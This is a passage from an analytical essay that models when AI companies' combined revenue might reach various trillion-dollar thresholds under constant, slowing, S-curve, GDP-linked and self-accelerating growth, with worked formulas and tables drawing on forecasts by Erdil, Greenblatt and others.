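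The AI Futures Project acknowledges in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) that revenue trends change all the time. Erdil gives the example of Nvidia, whose annualized revenue had in practice risen in a roughly straight line since early 2023, by about $20 billion every quarter. At that pace, $80 billion a year, Nvidia would need about 250 years to reach $20 trillion, instead of 7 to 8. Erdil considers the straight line clearly too pessimistic and expects something in between, but argues that allowing for any slowdown turns a forecast of eight years into one of several decades.

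## How far apart do the dates fall if growth slows as revenue rises?

In Erdil's middle forecast from April 2025, the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles. This lies between exponential growth, where the rate never falls, and straight-line growth, where it halves with every doubling. Erdil considers the middle forecast the most plausible path for the AI industry's revenue, mainly because Nvidia's growth was slowing and the internet industry's growth had dropped sharply after 2000. In the reference case, raising the threshold from $1 trillion to $10 trillion delays the extrapolated date by 11.5 years with this slowdown, compared with 2.1 years if revenue triples every year.

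### One doubling at a time

At the reference case's initial pace, revenue would double from $130 billion to $260 billion in seven and a half months. With a 30% slowdown per doubling, it takes nine months. By then the growth rate has fallen from 1.10 to 0.77, and the growth factor from 3× to 2.2×.

Each new doubling runs at 70% of the speed of the one before, so it takes 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43 times as long. The next one takes 13 months.

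| Revenue reaches | Time for this doubling | Date | Yearly growth at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| $260 billion | 0.8 years | Sept 2027 | 116% |
| $520 billion | 1.1 years | Oct 2028 | 71% |
| $1.04 trillion | 1.5 years | Apr 2030 | 46% |
| $2.08 trillion | 2.2 years | July 2032 | 30% |
| $4.16 trillion | 3.2 years | Sept 2035 | 20% |
| $8.32 trillion | 4.5 years | Mar 2040 | 14% |
| $16.6 trillion | 6.4 years | Aug 2046 | 9% |

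Each doubling takes 43% longer than the one before, and these increases compound, so the sixth takes about six times as long as the first. Together the six take 13.3 years, compared with 3.8 years if revenue triples every year. Raising the threshold from $1 trillion to $10 trillion adds the slow doublings at the bottom of the table, while the quick ones at the top are needed to reach either threshold.

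### A formula for the crossing date

The same slowdown can be written as a formula that works for any threshold. Call today's revenue *R*₀ and today's growth rate *g*₀. When revenue has risen to *R*, the growth rate is

*g* = *g*₀ × (*R* ÷ *R*₀)^(−*a*)

The exponent *a* sets how steep the slowdown is. Doubling revenue multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−*a*), so a 30% slowdown requires 2^(−*a*) = 0.7. In general,

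*a* = −log₂(1 − slowdown per doubling)

which gives *a* = 0.515 for 30%.

Revenue rises by *g* × *R* dollars a year. Adding up the time this takes from *R*₀ to a threshold *K* gives the wait:

*t* = ((*K* ÷ *R*₀)^*a* − 1) ÷ (*a* × *g*₀)

Both simpler patterns are special cases of this formula. As *a* approaches zero, it becomes the logarithmic rule for constant growth. At *a* = 1, growth is a straight line and the formula becomes (*K* − *R*₀) ÷ (*g*₀ × *R*₀), the revenue still to add divided by the fixed amount added each year.

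Epidemiologists use the same equation for the early spread of a disease. *Is it growing exponentially fast?* (Chowell and Viboud, 2016) uses total cases in place of revenue, and its "deceleration" parameter *p* equals 1 − *a*. When *p* is 0.5, new cases per day rise linearly and total cases grow roughly as the square of time. Erdil's 30% corresponds to *p* = 0.485, so revenue in the middle forecast also grows roughly as the square of time. The yearly increase in revenue keeps getting larger even as percentage growth shrinks. In the reference case, it is $143 billion at the start, $385 billion when revenue passes $1 trillion and nearly $1.2 trillion when revenue passes $10 trillion.

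The result depends on which measure of growth falls by 30% with each doubling of revenue. The formula uses the growth rate *g*, but people often quote growth as a percentage. Growth of 3× a year is 200%, and cutting that by 30% gives 140%, or 2.4× a year, whereas cutting *g* by 30% gives 2.2×. If the percentage fell by 30% with each doubling, revenue would reach $1 trillion after 2.7 years and $10 trillion after 10.1, a gap of 7.4 years instead of 11.5. Erdil does not specify the measure, but the remark that straight-line growth halves the growth rate with each doubling is exactly true of *g*, which is a reason to use *g* here.

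### Dates with a 30% slowdown

With a 30% slowdown, revenue in the reference case reaches $1 trillion after 3.3 years, in March 2030. It reaches $6 trillion after 10.9 years, in November 2037, and $10 trillion after 14.8 years, in September 2041. Reaching $100 trillion takes 52 years.

A tenfold higher threshold no longer adds the same delay at every revenue level. Going from $1 trillion to $10 trillion takes 11.5 years, and going from $10 trillion to $100 trillion takes 37.5. Each tenfold step takes 10^*a* times as long as the one before, or 3.3 times for a 30% slowdown.

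The slowdown spreads out the dates when revenue reaches the published thresholds. Leaving aside Larsen's lower limit, the thresholds run from Greenblatt's $1.2 trillion to the $120 trillion in You and Bye. If revenue triples every year, it crosses all of them between December 2028 and February 2033, a range of about four years. With the slowdown, it reaches $1.2 trillion in September 2030 and $120 trillion in 2084, a range of about 54 years.

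Guesses affect the date much more if growth slows as revenue rises. Lowering Greenblatt's multiplier for AI's effect on GDP from ten to three then delays the date by 4.8 years, instead of 13 months at constant growth. With the slowdown, revenue reaches Erdil's $20 trillion threshold 16 years after the $2 trillion version that Greenblatt preferred.

The longest of these waits also depend on growth falling without limit. You and Bye instead say it would be natural to expect growth to slow from 3× a year to 2×, then to 50%, then to the 20–30% of mature technology giants, although combined growth had sped up by August 2026. Under Erdil's rule, growth passes through the same stages, falling to 2× a year at about $320 billion in revenue, to 50% at about $900 billion and to 25% at $2.9 trillion, late in 2033.

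Under Erdil's rule the growth rate then keeps falling. If it settled at 25% a year instead, revenue would reach $10 trillion in mid-2039, about two years earlier. The difference is much larger for higher thresholds, because each further tenfold step would take 10.3 years, whereas under Erdil's rule the next would take 37.5 years and later ones even longer. A forecaster with a threshold near the size of the world economy therefore needs to estimate how fast a giant AI industry would grow, which can't be done from today's figures.

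### What a slightly higher threshold costs

When revenue reaches a threshold *K*, it is rising by *g* × *K* dollars a year, where *g* is the growth rate at that moment. Raising the threshold slightly, say by 1%, therefore delays the date by about 0.01 ÷ *g* years. This holds whether growth has been constant, slowing or speeding up until then.

If revenue triples every year, raising the threshold by 1% always delays the extrapolated date by about three days. With a 30% slowdown, revenue is growing by about 47% a year when it passes $1 trillion, and a 1% higher threshold delays the date by nine or ten days. At $10 trillion, revenue is growing by only 12% a year, and the delay is a month.

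Updating the GDP figure raises a threshold of 5% of world GDP from $6 trillion to $6.4 trillion. This delays the extrapolated date by five months if growth slows as revenue rises, compared with three weeks if it doesn't.

Letting the threshold rise with GDP has a much larger effect. The IMF's April projections imply that world GDP will grow by about 4.6% a year in dollar terms. Suppose it continues at that pace, and the forecaster keeps the threshold at 5% of GDP, starting from $6 trillion. The rising threshold delays the date by about two months if revenue triples every year. With the slowdown, it delays the date by more than six years, from November 2037 to early 2044, because revenue is growing only about 16% a year as it nears $6 trillion and the threshold is growing more than a quarter as fast.

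The starting revenue also matters more when growth slows. With a 30% slowdown and initial growth of 3× a year, revenue reaches $10 trillion after 16.4 years from the lowest estimate of the combined run rate, $108 billion, and after 13.5 years from the highest, $151 billion. The accounting choice behind these estimates shifts the date by almost three years, compared with less than four months at constant growth.

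The slowdown depends on how many times revenue has doubled since the start. A company growing 3× a year at $151 billion needs fewer doublings and avoids the slowest ones. If the higher starting figure also came with slower growth, the gap between the dates would be smaller.

Errors in the initial growth rate still change every wait by the same proportion, but the waits are longer when growth slows. If *g*₀ is 10% lower than in the reference case, the $10 trillion date comes 20 months later, compared with five months later at constant growth.

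### How much depends on the size of the slowdown

Erdil's 30% is an estimate, and other values give very different dates. The table uses the reference case throughout, and the brackets show the wait in years.

| Slowdown per doubling | $1 trillion | $6 trillion | $10 trillion | $120 trillion | Delay from $1 trillion to $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2028 (1.9) | 2030 (3.5) | 2030 (4.0) | 2033 (6.2) | 2.1 years |
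| 10% | 2029 (2.2) | 2031 (4.7) | 2032 (5.6) | 2037 (10.9) | 3.4 years |
| 20% | 2029 (2.6) | 2033 (6.9) | 2035 (8.6) | 2049 (22.6) | 6.0 years |
| 30% | 2030 (3.3) | 2037 (10.9) | 2041 (14.8) | 2084 (57.6) | 11.5 years |
| 50% (straight line) | 2033 (6.1) | 2068 (41.1) | 2096 (69.1) | 2866 (839) | 63 years |

For a threshold of $1 trillion, any slowdown from zero to 30% gives a date between late 2028 and early 2030. The range is narrow because revenue has to double only three times to reach $1 trillion, so the slowdown has little time to build up. The same range of slowdowns moves the date by almost 11 years for $10 trillion and by more than half a century for $120 trillion.

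The delays also grow faster than the slowdown. Raising the slowdown from 10% to 20% adds 2.6 years to the time revenue takes to grow from $1 trillion to $10 trillion, and raising it from 20% to 30% adds another 5.5. In the straight-line case, revenue rises by $143 billion a year and takes 63 years to cover the same $9 trillion gap.

Ordinary companies seem to slow much less than Erdil assumes. In *Scaling laws and a general theory for the growth of public companies*, Zhang, Kempes and colleagues (2021) analyzed 31,553 public companies in the US from 1950 to 2018. They measured size by assets and found that net income rises roughly as assets to the power 0.85. A company with twice the assets therefore has less than twice the income to pay for further growth. In their model, the percentage growth rate of its assets is 2^(−0.15) = 0.90 times as high, a slowdown of 10% per doubling.

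The figure for revenue is similar. Sales rise as assets to the power 0.90, so the same model implies that sales growth slows by about 11% each time sales double. Company size then grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, as in Erdil's middle forecast, but the power is around six or seven instead of two. Zhang and colleagues found nearly the same exponent, 0.83, for income among 3,160 Chinese companies.

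These results describe the average company, and some companies deviate a lot. Apple, for example, grew faster than predicted. Most of the companies also grew far more slowly than OpenAI and Anthropic, and the main model covers only those with positive net income, whereas OpenAI did not expect positive cash flow until 2029, according to Erdil. A company that pays for growth with investors' money can grow faster than its own income would allow for a while, then slow abruptly when the money runs short. The average is therefore weak evidence of how quickly AI revenue will slow, but it makes 10% a realistic value to test.

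Even a slowdown much smaller than 10% can make a forecast of size on a given day inaccurate. Chowell and Viboud simulated outbreaks with *p* = 0.96, a slowdown of only 2.7% per doubling. They fitted an exponential curve to the first 15 days of each outbreak and used it to forecast the next 15. The forecasts soon diverged from the simulated outbreaks. Fitting the curve to more of the early data made the estimate of the initial growth rate more biased.

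A small slowdown causes less error in crossing dates than in forecasts of revenue, at least while growth is fast. With a slowdown of 2.7%, revenue in the reference case would be $7.1 trillion in November 2030, 29% below the $10 trillion it would have reached with constant growth, but it would make up the difference in little more than four months. The slowdown also has fewer doublings over which to build up, because revenue needs only 6.3 to reach $10 trillion, while the simulated outbreaks went through about 14 in 30 days. A slowdown too small to notice in a few years of data therefore delays the $10 trillion date only a little, but one of 20% or 30% delays it a great deal.

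### Does any slowdown put the date decades away?

Erdil argues that any slowdown at all leads to multi-decade timelines, whether or not 30% is the right figure. We can check this by applying the formula to Erdil's own numbers.

The threshold is $20 trillion. The starting revenue is $157 billion a year, based on NVIDIA's sales of $39.3 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025 (NVIDIA, 2025). Revenue must double seven times to reach the threshold. Without a slowdown, Erdil's extrapolation gets there in seven to eight years, and the midpoint of 7.5 implies initial growth of 1.9× a year. The table adds a slowdown to this calculation and compares the results with the reference case, where growth starts at 3× a year.

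| Slowdown per doubling | Years to $20 trillion from April 2025, Erdil's figures | Years to $20 trillion from December 2026, reference case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 4.6 |
| 10% | 11 | 6.9 |
| 20% | 18 | 11.5 |
| 30% | 33 | 22 |
| 50% (straight line) | 195 | 139 |

The claim is too strong. A slowdown of 10% per doubling, close to the average that Zhang and colleagues found, puts the date in 2036, 11 years after Erdil's article. With a 20% slowdown, the wait is still less than 20 years. To reach 20 years, the slowdown has to be about 22% on Erdil's figures and about 29% in the reference case.

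A weaker version of the claim does hold, since even mild slowing makes eight years too short. A slowdown of 10% per doubling lengthens Erdil's wait by almost half, and 7.5% is enough to push the date beyond ten years. Erdil gave full automation of remote work within ten years a probability of about 30%, which makes sense for someone who thinks growth will probably slow by more than 7.5% per doubling.

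The 30% slowdown gives a later date than Erdil's median forecast of about 20 years for the automation of remote work. The two are easier to reconcile because the median also draws on a separate argument about computing power. Erdil estimated that in 20 years, spending $10 trillion a year on data centers could buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains. With a 30% slowdown, Nvidia's revenue would be about $8 trillion a year by then, which roughly supports the spending Erdil had in mind for the 2040s but is still well short of $20 trillion.

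Nvidia has not followed the middle forecast so far. Its yearly revenue growth rose from 78% in early 2025 to 103% in the third quarter of its 2027 fiscal year, when it reported revenue of $115.8 billion. If the forecast restarts from those figures, revenue would reach $20 trillion in about seven years with a 10% slowdown and about 16 years with a 30% slowdown.

If the threshold is Greenblatt's $2 trillion instead of $20 trillion, revenue in the reference case would cross it in May 2032, after five and a half years, even if growth slows by 30% each time revenue doubles. Erdil's argument for a timeline of several decades therefore needs both a fairly steep slowdown and a high threshold.

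## Can a threshold be too high for slowing revenue ever to reach?

When growth slows with each doubling of revenue, revenue still reaches every threshold eventually, even if not until 2866. Under some other kinds of slowdown, it never reaches the higher thresholds. For example, if the growth rate halves every two years, revenue in the reference case never passes $3.1 trillion. It would cross a $1 trillion threshold in 2029 but never reach one of $6 trillion.

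### Growth that fades with the calendar

In Erdil's middle forecast, the growth rate falls only when revenue rises. It could instead fall as time passes, whatever revenue does. This might happen if most growth comes from people and businesses taking up a new technology, a process that You and Bye expect to slow significantly after a few years. The simplest version has the growth rate shrink by the same proportion every year:

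*g* = *g*₀ × e^(−*λt*)

Here *t* is the time in years and *λ* sets how fast the growth rate falls. If the growth rate halves every two years, *λ* is ln 2 ÷ 2, or about 0.347. With growth slowing this way, revenue follows a Gompertz curve.

Adding up the growth rate over *t* years gives the total rise in the logarithm of revenue:

ln(*R* ÷ *R*₀) = (*g*₀ ÷ *λ*) × (1 − e^(−*λt*))

The part in the last brackets gets ever closer to 1 but never reaches it, so the logarithm can never rise by more than *g*₀ ÷ *λ*. That puts a ceiling on revenue:

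revenue ceiling = *R*₀ × e^(*g*₀ ÷ *λ*)

If the growth rate halves every two years, *g*₀ ÷ *λ* is 1.10 ÷ 0.347 = 3.17. Revenue can therefore multiply by at most e^3.17 = 23.8, from $130 billion to $3.1 trillion. It reaches $634 billion after two years, $1.4 trillion after four and $2.1 trillion after six, when it is growing only 15% a year.

*A General Description of Growth Trends* (2022) gives an equivalent formula that shows why this pattern has a ceiling and Erdil's does not. On a Gompertz curve, the growth rate at revenue *R* is *λ* × ln(ceiling ÷ *R*), so each doubling of revenue lowers it by a fixed amount, *λ* × ln 2. With a halving time of two years, that amount is 0.24, so a growth rate that starts at 1.10 would reach zero before the fifth doubling. Erdil's rule removes 30% of the remaining growth rate with each doubling, so no number of doublings brings it to zero.

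The two patterns are similar at first. The first doubling of revenue on this Gompertz curve cuts the growth rate by 22%, less than Erdil's 30%, and revenue reaches $1 trillion after 3.0 years instead of 3.3. But the fourth doubling cuts the growth rate by 64%.

The table gives the ceiling and the crossing dates for several halving times, with the wait in years in brackets.

| Growth rate halves every | Revenue ceiling | $1 trillion | $6 trillion | $10 trillion | $120 trillion |
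|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $630 billion | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| 2 years | $3.1 trillion | 2029 (3.0) | Never | Never | Never |
| 3 years | $15 trillion | 2029 (2.4) | 2034 (7.1) | 2037 (10.6) | Never |
| 4 years | $74 trillion | 2029 (2.2) | 2032 (5.4) | 2033 (6.7) | Never |
| 5 years | $360 trillion | 2029 (2.1) | 2031 (4.8) | 2032 (5.7) | 2041 (14.3) |

With a halving time of two to five years, extrapolated revenue always reaches $1 trillion in 2029, but depending on the halving time it could reach $10 trillion as early as 2032 or never reach it.

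Slowing revenue can reach a threshold only if the time its growth rate takes to halve is more than 0.69 times the time revenue would need to reach the threshold at constant growth. This halving time must exceed 1.3 years for a threshold of $1 trillion, 2.7 years for $10 trillion and 4.3 years for $120 trillion.

When a threshold is just below the ceiling on revenue, raising it slightly can delay the date revenue reaches it by many years. With a halving time of three years, revenue reaches $14 trillion after 18 years and $15 trillion after 28, but never reaches $15.2 trillion. The ceiling depends heavily on initial revenue growth. With a halving time of two years, initial growth of 2× a year gives a ceiling of $960 billion, and 4× gives $7.1 trillion. With this halving time, revenue can reach a $6 trillion threshold only if initial growth is at least 3.8× a year.

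### How quickly does growth fade at software companies?

Investors in software companies already use a rule of this kind. *SaaS Metrics* (Chang, 2020) describes one from the venture capital firm Scale for companies that sell software by subscription. A company's annual growth rate tends to be 85% of the previous year's, so it halves about every four years. The rule covers companies with revenue of $1 million to $1 billion and growth of 10% to 120% a year.

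That range is wide, which is some evidence that growth fades with time. If growth faded only with size, fast-growing companies would lose a larger share of their growth rate each year, because their revenue doubles more often. If each doubling cut the growth rate by 15%, a company growing 120% a year would lose about 17% of its growth rate in a year, and one growing 10% would lose about 2%. Under Chang's rule, both would lose the same share. The rule describes only a tendency, and individual companies vary widely around it.

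More recent figures are much worse. ChartMogul's *The Slow Decay of Growth (and how to avoid it)* covers more than 700 private software companies that grew at least 20% in 2024. The median company's growth in 2025 was 43% of its 2024 growth, while the top quarter kept 80% or more. Among companies whose revenue at least tripled in 2024, a third grew less than 25% in 2025 and only 13% at least tripled again.

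These figures probably exaggerate how much growth usually slows. A sample of companies that have just had a good year includes some that were lucky, and their growth would fall back anyway. Many of the companies are also tiny, since the minimum for inclusion was $10,000 of monthly recurring revenue.

The differences between these rates strongly affect the ceiling. Suppose revenue in the reference case triples in the first year, and each later year's percentage growth is a fixed share of the previous year's.

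| Growth kept each year | Revenue ceiling | Years to $1 trillion | Years to $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43% (ChartMogul, median) | $1.3 trillion | 3.0 | Never |
| 80% (ChartMogul, top quarter) | $140 trillion | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| 85% (Chang) | $1,600 trillion | 1.9 | 4.8 |

The ceilings differ by a factor of more than a thousand, and the highest is 13 times the size of the world economy. A figure that large means little beyond showing that revenue has no practical ceiling under Chang's rule.

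The ceiling also depends on whether percentage growth or the growth rate *g* falls by 15% a year. If *g* did, the ceiling would be $112 trillion, just short of world GDP, instead of $1,600 trillion.

OpenAI and Anthropic are far outside the range of Chang's data, with 130 times the revenue of its largest companies and faster growth than any of them. The software figures therefore can't be used to estimate a fading rate for AI. But they make it hard to rule out a revenue ceiling of a few trillion dollars, because growth at many software companies fades fast enough to imply one.

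### The logistic curve hides its ceiling

According to the review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), the Gompertz curve is one of the two S-shaped curves that technology forecasters use most. The other is the logistic curve, where the growth rate depends on how much of the ceiling *K* is left:

*g* = *r* × (1 − *R* ÷ *K*)

The constant *r* is the rate at which revenue would grow if it were tiny compared with the ceiling. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which is about growth in AI capabilities, describes the logistic as exponential growth plus a damping term that starts small and eventually dominates. A logistic curve is therefore almost indistinguishable from an exponential one for most of its course.

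In the reference case, revenue with a ceiling of $15 trillion would never reach a $20 trillion threshold. The dates for lower thresholds depend on how growth slows. On a logistic curve, revenue would still be growing 2.8× a year when it passed $1 trillion, and would reach $6 trillion in October 2030 and $10 trillion a year later. On a Gompertz curve, growth would already have slowed to 1.9× a year at $1 trillion. Revenue would reach $6 trillion in January 2034 and $10 trillion in July 2037, almost six years later than on the logistic curve.

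*The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (2026), a survey of models of how products spread, describes Gompertz growth as front-loaded. On a Gompertz curve, the yearly increase in dollars is largest when revenue is at 37% of the ceiling, compared with 50% on a logistic curve.

A logistic forecast is most useful when the ceiling is known from the start. *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) applies the logistic curve to ways of generating power, where the ceiling is total electricity consumption. On a logarithmic axis, the curve bends visibly only when a technology has almost saturated its market.

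AI revenue has no agreed upper limit. World GDP is an obvious candidate, though not a strict one, because revenue and GDP measure different things. Even as a ceiling, it would hardly change the dates for most thresholds. A logistic curve with a ceiling of $120 trillion reaches $10 trillion only about four weeks later than constant growth does. The argument that AI revenue can't outgrow the world economy is therefore a good objection to a $120 trillion threshold but a poor one to a $10 trillion threshold.

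### Can early revenue reveal the ceiling?

An S-curve fitted to the revenue so far may not give a reliable estimate of the ceiling. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) finds that such fits often match past data closely but forecast badly, unless the data run from before the inflection point to after it. The inflection point is where the yearly increase in dollars begins to shrink. In the reference case, a Gompertz curve with a halving time of two years reaches it in spring 2030, at about $1.1 trillion, and one with a halving time of three years reaches it in 2033, at $5.6 trillion. By the time a forecaster could estimate the ceiling well, revenue would already be more than a third of it.

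A LessWrong essay, *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, compares five curves that start at the same value and slope and differ only in how the damping term depends on size. Four level off, at 0.5, 0.67, 1 and 2, while the fifth has no damping and never levels off. A forecaster who assumes a logistic or Gompertz curve is therefore assuming a form of damping that the early data can't confirm.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) ran into this problem when it fitted several curves to the length of tasks that AI models can complete, as measured by the evaluator METR. An S-shaped model fitted best, although the paper acknowledges that its comparison with METR's exponential curve isn't rigorous, because the S-shaped model has more parameters to adjust. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts this forecast first in a list of predictions that growth was about to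 level off. Second is a series of forecasts that expected solar power installations to flatten, year after year, while they kept growing. A list of failed predictions can show that people are bad at judging when growth will level off, but it can't show that growth never will.

The paper on AI capabilities treats ordinary language models and later reasoning models as separate components, each with its own curve. Its forecast of a slowdown therefore depends on no further breakthrough being as large as reasoning. The same uncertainty applies to revenue forecasts, because growth that looks continuous can consist of several S-curves, each starting before the last has finished.

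For example, any revenue ceiling based on GPT-3's customers would have been far too low, however well the curve fitted. You and Bye report that GPT-3, the model that came before ChatGPT, earned OpenAI tens of millions of dollars a year at most. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then lifted the company's annualized revenue to $1 billion in 2023.

*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) calls this error "low ceiling bias". Its model of how firms adopt AI adds up three waves, with ceilings of 4.0, 3.5 and 2.5, for a total of 10, the top of its scale. This corrects the bias for those three waves, but the total would still be too low if there were a fourth.

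A single new wave of growth can let revenue reach a threshold it would otherwise never reach. Suppose the growth rate halves every two years, but in December 2028, when revenue is $634 billion, a new kind of AI product restores growth to 3× a year, after which it fades as before. The ceiling on revenue would rise from $3.1 trillion to $15 trillion, and revenue would reach the $6 trillion threshold in mid-2032. Each further wave of this kind, two years after the last, would multiply the ceiling by 4.9.

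You and Bye leave open whether each new level of capability brings its own wave of adoption or the market for frontier AI as a whole saturates. The answer matters more to a forecaster with a high threshold than any estimate of how quickly growth is now slowing, because it determines whether the ceiling on revenue stays where it is.

### Growth that settles at a mature rate

The growth rate may also stop falling once an industry matures. The slowdown You and Bye describe follows this pattern, with revenue tripling each year, then doubling, then growing 50%, and finally 20–30% a year, but they don't say how long each stage would last. If the first three stages last a year each, revenue in the reference case rises from $130 billion to $390 billion, then $780 billion, then $1.17 trillion in December 2029. The table shows what happens after that, and what changes if each stage lasts two years.

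| Length of each stage | Mature growth | $1 trillion | $6 trillion | $10 trillion | $120 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 30% | July 2029 | Feb 2036 | Feb 2038 | 2047 |
| One year | 25% | July 2029 | Mar 2037 | July 2039 | 2050 |
| One year | 20% | July 2029 | Nov 2038 | Sept 2041 | 2055 |
| Two years | 25% | Oct 2028 | July 2031 | Oct 2032 | 2043 |

No threshold is too high here, because revenue that grows by any fixed percentage a year eventually passes it. Once growth has settled at 25% a year, each tenfold increase in revenue takes 10.3 years.

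The $10 trillion date depends more on the length of the fast stages than on the mature growth rate. Extending each stage from one year to two brings the date forward by almost seven years, because revenue is nearly nine times larger when growth slows to the mature rate. Raising the mature rate from 20% to 30% brings the date forward by about three and a half years.

A mature growth rate of 25% may also be too high. With one-year stages, revenue has to grow at that rate for more than nine years after passing $1 trillion to reach $10 trillion. MOI Global's *A World of Accelerating Growth* (2022) cites a study Michael Mauboussin co-wrote on sales growth since 1950 among the 1,000 largest companies by market value. Even among those that started with less than $325 million in revenue, only 18.1% grew by more than 20% a year for ten years.

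Those figures are for single companies, and an industry can grow faster than its oldest companies when new ones join. But the reference case follows only OpenAI and Anthropic, so newcomers' revenue doesn't count toward the threshold. If the two companies' mature growth were 10% a year, they would still reach $10 trillion, but not until 2052, and nobody can say much today about the AI industry that far ahead.

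### Thresholds that rise with the world economy

The thresholds above are fixed in dollars, but a threshold set as a share of world GDP rises every year, and slowing revenue may never reach it.

World GDP has been growing by roughly 5% a year in dollars. The World Bank series on FRED shows average growth of 4.6% from 2021 to 2025, with 4% in 2024 and 6% in 2025. That average matches the pace in the IMF's April projections, while the October forecasts, as Voronoi reports them, imply nearly 6% a year from 2023 to 2026. The calculations below assume 5% annual growth from $120 trillion and leave out any extra growth AI might cause.

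If revenue triples every year, making the threshold grow with GDP delays the date only slightly. The ratio of revenue to GDP grows at the difference between their continuous growth rates, 1.10 − 0.05 = 1.05 per year, so even matching all of world GDP takes only three and a half months longer than reaching a fixed $120 trillion.

If revenue growth slows by 30% with each doubling, assuming that world GDP grows 5% a year instead of the IMF's 4.6% moves the date when revenue reaches 5% of world GDP from early 2044 to April 2045. With the same slowdown, revenue never reaches 10% of world GDP.

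AI revenue gains on the world economy only while it grows faster. In this case, its growth rate keeps falling and drops to 5% a year, the same as GDP's, at the end of 2064. Revenue is then $55 trillion and world GDP is about $770 trillion, so the ratio between them peaks at 7.2%. Revenue continues to rise after that, but GDP grows faster and the ratio declines. Revenue would have crossed a fixed threshold of $12 trillion, 10% of today's GDP, in 2043, when 10% of GDP would be almost $27 trillion.

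Which thresholds are out of reach is sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. If world GDP grew by 4.6% a year instead of 5%, the ratio of revenue to world GDP would peak at 8.4%, barely above the 8.3% that $10 trillion represents today. A forecaster who turned a $10 trillion threshold into a share of GDP would therefore get a very late date with 4.6% growth and no date with 5%. The size of the slowdown matters more. With GDP growing 5% a year, the ratio peaks at about 20% if the slowdown is 25% per doubling. If it is 35%, the ratio peaks at 3.5%, below even a 5% threshold.

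When the threshold grows with GDP, whether revenue ever reaches it depends on how revenue growth slows. On the Gompertz curve with a halving time of three years, the date for reaching 5% of GDP moves from January 2034 to August 2037. Revenue's share of GDP peaks at 5.3% in 2040 and then falls toward zero, because revenue levels off while GDP keeps growing. If You and Bye's stages last one year each and mature growth is 25%, revenue reaches 5% of GDP in early 2040, three years after it reaches a fixed $6 trillion, and its share keeps rising. If mature growth were only 5%, revenue would keep pace with GDP and stay at about 0.8% of it forever.

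Most of the published thresholds are based on GDP or wages, so they should rise as these grow. Keeping a threshold at its current dollar value gradually lowers it relative to GDP or wages.

The threshold should rise at least with prices, though one could reasonably argue that it shouldn't rise with the rest of GDP growth, because AI doesn't need to earn more to be transformative just because the world has become richer. If prices rise 2% a year and revenue growth slows by 30% per doubling, adjusting for inflation alone moves the $10 trillion date from September 2041 to January 2045. If revenue triples every year, the adjustment moves the date by less than a month.

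## What if AI speeds up its own revenue growth?

Growth usually slows as an industry matures, but AI might be an exception because it can do some of the work of making better AI. Growth in one year could then raise growth in the next. If the growth rate rises by 10% each time revenue doubles, instead of falling, revenue in the reference case reaches $10 trillion after 3.0 years and $100 trillion a year later.

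### How growth could feed itself

In one feedback loop, AI companies spend revenue on chips, use them to train better models and serve more customers, and so earn more revenue. By itself, this loop sustains growth without speeding it up. Suppose each chip earns $10,000 a year, as Erdil estimated in 2025, and companies spend a fixed share of revenue on chips. A company with twice the revenue then buys twice as many chips and adds twice as much revenue, so its percentage growth rate stays the same. For that rate to rise, the company has to earn more from each dollar it spends on chips. Erdil saw no reason to expect a dramatic rise in revenue per chip until AI automates the whole economy, and thought it might even fall by the end of the decade.

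The AI Futures Project relies on a different loop, in which AI speeds up AI research. AI that writes code and plans experiments helps researchers build the next model sooner, and that model helps them more. An AI company can run this loop internally, without selling more. Progress keeps accelerating only if AI's ability to find improvements grows faster than the difficulty of finding them.

Some evidence suggests that this has begun. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it has historically. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, and the update concludes that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. METR's estimate is rough, and METR would not be surprised by a total speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

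Erdil doubts that research automation can go far without the rest of the economy. A researcher's job involves much more than writing code, so automating it may be about as hard as automating remote work in general. Research also needs real-world data and computing power for experiments, which more AI researchers would not supply. Erdil gave only about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, AI software would improve ten times as fast for at least a few months while the stock of computing power no more than doubled.

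METR's estimated speedup of 1.7 times is far below tenfold, so it doesn't refute that forecast. Erdil also expected that neither economic nor algorithmic progress would accelerate much until AI had automated much of the economy. The estimate counts against that expectation, since AI revenue is still only about 0.1% of world GDP.

Erdil does believe in a feedback loop from broad automation. When AI does much of the world's work, output rises, and people can invest the extra output in chip factories, data centers and everything else AI needs. The larger AI industry then automates more work. This loop could be very powerful, but it starts late, because AI has to transform a large part of the economy before the extra output is big enough to matter.

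Greenblatt's argument against a slowdown doesn't depend on AI speeding up its own revenue growth. Revenue from most new products levels off as adoption becomes complete, but Greenblatt argued in 2025 that AI revenue was growing mostly because the technology kept improving, so there was no particular reason for growth to slow until investment or computing power ran short. Greenblatt guessed that chip factories would reach their limits around 2029. If revenue triples every year in the reference case, it rises from $1.3 trillion to $3.8 trillion during 2029, so a chip shortage would begin to slow growth soon after the $1 trillion threshold. Greenblatt still thought growth would probably slow, and gave a roughly 35% chance that US revenue would pass $600 billion before 2030 with growth staying at least exponential until then.

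### Dates when growth accelerates

The slowdown formula also covers acceleration if its exponent *a* is negative. If the growth rate rises 10% with each doubling of revenue, then 2^(−*a*) = 1.1, so *a* = −0.1375. The first doubling takes 7.2 months, and each later one takes 91% as long as the one before.

The table shows the wait in years from December 2026 for several rates of acceleration. The last column gives the time by which revenue has passed every threshold, however high.

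| Rise in growth rate per doubling | $1 trillion | $10 trillion | $120 trillion | Delay from $1 trillion to $10 trillion | Every threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 4.0 | 6.2 | 2.1 | Never |
| 5% | 1.7 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 1.7 | 12.9 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 6.6 |
| 20% | 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 3.5 |

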